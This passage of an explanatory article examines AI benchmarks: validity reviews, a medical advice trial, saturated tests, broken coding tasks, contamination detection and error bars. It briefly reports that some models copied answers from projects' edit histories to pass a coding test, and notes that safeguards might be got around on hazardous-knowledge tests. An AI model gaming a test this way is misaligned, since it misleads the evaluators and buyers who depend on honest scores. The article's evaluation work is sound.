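The 94.9% may slightly overstate the models' ability. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favored longer answers. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, which still did better than the people using models.

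Bean, Payne and colleagues also tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly.

This part of the study is weaker than the trial. Some scenarios had very few matching questions, such as six for tinnitus and ten for the brain haemorrhage. A score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which would hide much of any real relationship. Three models are also too few to show whether models with better exam scores generally help people more.

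The trial shows that advising the public requires a different ability from answering medical exam questions. That ability includes asking for missing symptoms and making the most important advice hard to overlook. The trial doesn't suggest that the models' exam scores were false, but those scores didn't measure this ability well. Neither did tests in which a language model played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results on this task were unrelated to real people's across the scenarios.

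The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the figures don't describe today's models. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher MedQA score isn't enough to show that they do.

### How benchmark makers check validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Andrew Bean, who led the medical trial, also led this review, in which 29 experts examined 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences, published up to 2024. About 53% of the papers presented evidence that their test was valid, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

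About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. It is hard to check whether a test measures "reasoning" if researchers disagree about what reasoning is.

The choice of questions can limit a score's meaning even when the definition is clear. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

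These problems aren't specific to multiple choice, which was the only format in 18.5% of the benchmarks. The review also doesn't prove that the other 47% of tests are invalid, since a test can work well even if its makers published no evidence for it. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Still, benchmarks usually haven't been checked against real work.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

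Some safety tests use multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system. A high score can't establish that a model is dangerous in practice. The model may have recognised the right option without being able to produce the answer itself. An attacker also needs more than knowledge, including materials, practical skill and a way to avoid being caught. The model would also have to usefully help a person who may not know what to ask, and the medical trial found large drops in performance at that stage.

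A low score used to be more useful. If a model did badly on the basic facts, it probably couldn't guide anyone through the harder steps. Suppose that 10% of new models could give serious help with an attack, and that 99% of those would pass the test, compared with 20% of the others. A model that failed would then have only about a 0.1% chance of being able to give such help:

0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.001 / 0.721 = 0.14%.

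Suppose that models have improved and 95% of the harmless ones pass too. Almost no model fails, so the test can rarely provide this reassurance. Passing is also barely informative, because it raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 10.4%. These percentages are invented, but any test where nearly every model scores close to the ceiling has the same problem.

A low score can also be misleading if the model refused to answer. Vals AI, for example, counted Claude Fable 5's refusals on GPQA Diamond as wrong answers. An evaluator who treated that score as a measure of knowledge would badly underestimate what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

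## What makes published scores more informative

When almost every model passes a test, the obvious remedy is a harder test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its Intelligence Index five times between January and October 2026, partly for this reason. Its experience helps show what harder tests can and can't fix.

### Harder tests

In January the firm released version 4.0 of the index and dropped MMLU-Pro, the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5.2 almost 97% on AIME. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in the testing firm.

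The new tests were much harder and left models room to improve. On CritPt, a set of unpublished physics problems, the best model scored 11.6%. But the three leading models still finished close together on the overall index, with scores of 51, 49 and 48.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of its index. GPQA Diamond counted for only 6% of it, so a three-point lead on the exam added less than a fifth of a point to a model's index score. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the exam from the index, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated".

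The firm also made one test harder by cutting questions. For version 5.0, it took the 70 questions of a revised CritPt and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models also solved the other 30, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Cutting those questions widens the lead from about six points to 11, but the difference is still four or five questions. The shorter test costs less to run, but it doesn't provide better evidence of which model is stronger.

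Harder tasks cost more to run. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost an average of $7.63 per task in version 4.3 of the index and $13.04 in version 5.0.

### The nine tests in version 5.0

Artificial Analysis released version 5.0 on October 27. It divides the index equally between knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge and reasoning.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Tasks or questions | Private questions or answers |
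|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many source files | 15% | 91 | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business software | 5% | 657 | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | 100 | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% | 132 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 10% | 66 | No |
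| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research at the command line | 15% | 70 | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | 3,000 | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | A refined version of Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 1,000 | No |

None of the nine is a multiple-choice test. Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond as open-answer, but Scale Labs says 24% of the questions in the original exam are multiple-choice, so some of the 1,000 questions may still list answer options.

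Artificial Analysis has kept multiple choice in a separate index for "decision models", which are used to choose between given options. The format is realistic for a model that sorts invoices, since the task is to pick a category from a list. The index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. Another of its tests checks whether a model makes the same decision after the options are reordered or reworded.

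The equal weights are a judgement, since no calculation can establish that coding should count as much as science. Lambert says, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," where hill-climbing means raising a score step by step. He also thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

The choice of tests has a large effect on the ranking. When Artificial Analysis first tested GPT-6 Astra, the model tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by five points. Version 4.2, published soon afterwards, put Astra four points ahead of Sol. In version 4.3, Astra led Sol by six points and tied with Fable 5.1. The models were the same throughout, so a buyer's idea of how much Astra had improved would have depended heavily on which version they saw. The later versions may well be closer to what customers need, but the score changes don't prove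 that.

### When the replacement test is broken

A model can't pass a coding task by picking a letter, but the task has more parts that can go wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave contamination as a reason for abandoning that test and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, which it expected to give a clearer signal (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

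OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents investigated each one, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken.

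Some tasks had tests that checked for details missing from the instructions, or instructions that suggested the wrong behaviour, so a good solution could fail. Other tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. Good guesses or knowledge of the original solution could explain some of these. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent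 of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Scores on tests with written answers depend on the program or model that grades them. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models, which raised scores slightly but left most of the ranking unchanged. A month later it corrected errors in one test's answer key and fixed another test that had been rejecting code for running slowly. Multiple-choice keys can also contain errors, but checking a letter against a key is much simpler than grading a written answer. Answer matching, in which the grader is given the official answer, makes scores depend less on the grader but can't correct errors in the key.

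### Private and replaced questions

Private questions are meant to prevent contamination. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% of its index in version 4.2, then raised it to 45% and later to 60%. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a testing programme in July that also keeps its data from developers. It will first test models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

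The reasoning behind private tests is stronger than the evidence, since the only comparison across many benchmarks included just four private ones. Mistakes in private tests are also harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks were public, but outsiders can't audit the 132 tasks in FrontierCode. Cognition wrote those tasks and sells its own coding agent, so outsiders have to trust that it was careful and impartial.

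A tester can reduce this problem by publishing a sample that is about as hard as the private questions. Artificial Analysis released part of AA-Omniscience after adjusting the sample so that models scored about the same on it as on the private questions. If a later model does much better on the public sample than on the private questions, it has probably learned from the sample. Outsiders can also check the sample for errors, though finding none doesn't guarantee that the private questions have none.

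Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from a leak, but it makes old and new scores harder to compare. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience in October, models' net scores fell by an average of two points but a median of 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. Those models may have benefited from the old public questions, which the firm removed. But the firm also removed questions that most models could answer and corrected faulty ones, and those changes could explain the fall instead.

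### CapBencher's alarm for leaked answers

*CapBencher*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a way to publish a test without giving away its answers. The organisers alter each question so that it has several valid answers, then choose one at random as the only answer that earns the point.

In the garden question from earlier, now asked without its options, the longer side is 23 metres. The organisers could add the instruction "Add either 0 or 1 to your result", which makes 23 and 24 both valid, and then toss a coin to decide which one goes in the key. If the coin picks 24, someone who reads the key can't tell whether the true length is 23 or 24. A model that can solve the problem still has only a 50% chance of matching the key, even if it always adds 0, because the organisers chose at random.

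An honest model that knows everything should therefore score about 50%. On 100 questions, the number of matches has a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

The chance of getting at least *x* matches is the sum of the binomial probabilities from *x* to 100:

| Matches out of 100 | Chance of at least this many for a perfect, honest model |
|---|---|
| 55 | 18% |
| 59 | 4.4% |
| 60 | 2.8% |
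| 65 | 0.18% |
| 70 | 0.004% |

With the usual 5% threshold, 59 matches would flag a model. But if the organisers test 50 models that know every answer and have had no exposure to the key, about two will reach 59 by chance. Dividing the threshold by 50 gives 0.1%, which requires 66 matches. A score of 70 would be very strong evidence that the model had some exposure to the key.

A low score is much less reassuring. Suppose that a model can solve half the problems, so its honest score would be 25%. If it has memorised 40% of the key, it will score

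0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%.

The leak has more than doubled the model's score, but 55 matches wouldn't be enough for the method to detect it. The method works best on models that score close to the maximum. It also can't detect a model that was trained on similar questions without seeing the answer key.

*CapBencher* reports that the altered tests keep models in the same order. That should be true on average, but the random key makes small differences harder to see. If one model can solve 96% of the problems and another 90%, their expected scores are 48% and 45%. The gap halves and the noise roughly doubles, so in a single run the organisers would need about 15 times as many questions to separate the models as reliably as before. Repeating the questions would help only if the models varied their choices. Organisers who keep the full list of valid answers can avoid this problem by grading privately,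 but then outsiders can't reproduce the exact scores.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes another way to detect contamination. Before releasing a test, its creators have a language model reword the questions with a slight preference for words selected with a secret key. A model that later trains on the questions picks up traces of that preference. In experiments with models of one billion parameters, the method detected contamination that had raised accuracy on an easy science test by only 5%, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is the chance that a model that hadn't trained on the test would show traces at least this strong. The paper makes the common mistake of calling it an upper bound on the probability that the model hasn't trained on the test. Watermarking doesn't change how the test is scored, but it has to be done before release, so it can't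 help with MMLU or GPQA, which are already public.

### Using judges on a saturated test

If several models answer a question correctly, a judge can still compare what they wrote. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to do this efficiently on four saturated tests, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. They took eight models with similar scores on each test and had a language model rank their answers to each question.

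SEAL picks the best of eight answers with a knockout tournament of seven matches, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 judgements. One call first sorts the answers into rough tiers so that strong ones don't meet too early. The judge works from fixed principles and a checklist, and another model makes the checklist more specific after each round. These extra steps bring the average to about 12 calls per question. On HumanEval, the tournament cost $59, while comparing every pair cost $174.

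The checklists can detect real differences. One HumanEval problem requires a function that checks whether three inputs are whole numbers. The first checklist covered only whether the code handled details the tests had missed. Later versions covered whether it checked all three inputs and rejected 3.0, which has a decimal type in the programming language.

The tournament's rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 with those from comparing every pair, and the same model came first on all four tests. Both methods rely on a language model's judgement, so this agreement shows that the tournament approximates the full comparison well, but not that the judge is right. On the arithmetic test GSM8K, the ranking from comparing every pair had a correlation of −0.57 with the ranking by accuracy. The judge may have rated models with slightly lower accuracy more highly because their reasoning was better,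 or because of their writing style. Comparing the rankings with results on harder problems, as another study of saturated tests did, would help decide between these explanations.

### Error bars

An error bar tells a reader how much of a lead could be luck, but its width depends on the claim. Suppose a model always answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40. Its average score is 90%. Variation between the questions contributes 0.04 to the variance of a single mark, and luck within each question contributes 0.05. With *r* runs, the standard error is

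√((0.04 + 0.05 / *r*) / 200).

The standard error is 2.1 points with one run and 1.6 with five. More runs can't reduce it below 1.4, because the 200 questions may be easier or harder than others on the same subjects. If the claim is only about these 200 questions, the variance between questions (0.04) no longer counts, and the standard error with five runs is 0.7 points. A developer could honestly publish either 1.6 or 0.7 for the same results, so it needs to state which kind of error it means.

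A separate NIST report on this problem, introduced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, analyses results from 22 AI models on tests including GPQA Diamond. It distinguishes accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent, and recommends considering statistical models that estimate the effects of questions and AI systems together. Executive Gov reports that these can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages, but only if the analyst specifies them correctly.

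Error bars matter for agent tests too, because these often have few tasks. The four coding and science tests in version 5.0 have between 40 and 132 tasks each and together make up half of the index. For Claude Opus 5.5, the small number of tasks alone could produce a standard error of up to about 1.5 index points. Its 58 to 57 lead over GPT-6 Astra when the firm launched the version is therefore too small to mean much. Scale Labs gives models the same rank on its own leaderboard when the difference between them isn't statistically significant. The extra analysis costs almost nothing, although repeated runs can be expensive.

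### Disclosure and independent reruns

Full disclosure of the test protocol lets readers judge whether two scores are comparable. A useful note under a launch table might look like this invented one:

> We tested the model on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions at high effort, without tools, and we have published the prompt. The score is the average of five runs, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Refusals would have counted as wrong, but there were none. We tested every rival model at its highest effort setting.

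The developer already has this information, so publishing it takes little effort. Readers of the note still wouldn't know how many variants or other tests the developer had tried.

There is official guidance on such practices, but it isn't binding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) in January 2026. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version by early December. In November, NIST released another first draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI improves what people can do. "SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.

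In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on the January draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers to check whether a test is saturated before using it on leading models. It also advises them to record every change they make to a prompt or grader and to check automatic grading against human judgement on a sample of answers. The guidance requires the same grading for every model but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance, so a tester could put more effort into a model it favours. It also warns that automatic grading can lead testers to measure whatever is easy for a machine to score.

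Independent reruns can reveal problems that disclosure doesn't, such as a mistake in the developer's test code. They also let a tester use one setup for every model, as the Center for AI Safety did for SWE-Bench Pro. But the tester still has to choose the effort settings. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. A small organisation may be able to afford only the low-effort run. Outsiders also can't rerun the 60% of the index that depends on private tests.

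### Deciding when to retire a test

A test that no longer separates the leading models can still be useful for evaluating weaker ones, or for noticing that a new model has become worse at something. When Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, an instruction-following test, from its index in June, it said it would keep running the test and publishing the results. This takes a little computing time, but it preserves the older comparisons and keeps a saturated test from affecting the main ranking.

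Deciding when to change the tests is harder. The firm said it had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches, then decided in September that it couldn't wait for version 5.0. Changing tests just after a launch can alter the new model's rank, and the companies affected may suspect favouritism even if there was none. Publishing a rule for the timing beforehand would reduce this concern.

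A rule for dropping a benchmark should require that the leading scores are close together and that the top score is near the test's real ceiling, which means checking the answer key first. If closeness were the only condition, a tester would have dropped GPQA Diamond in 2025, when its scores had only stagnated below the ceiling. By September 2026, GPQA Diamond probably met both conditions.
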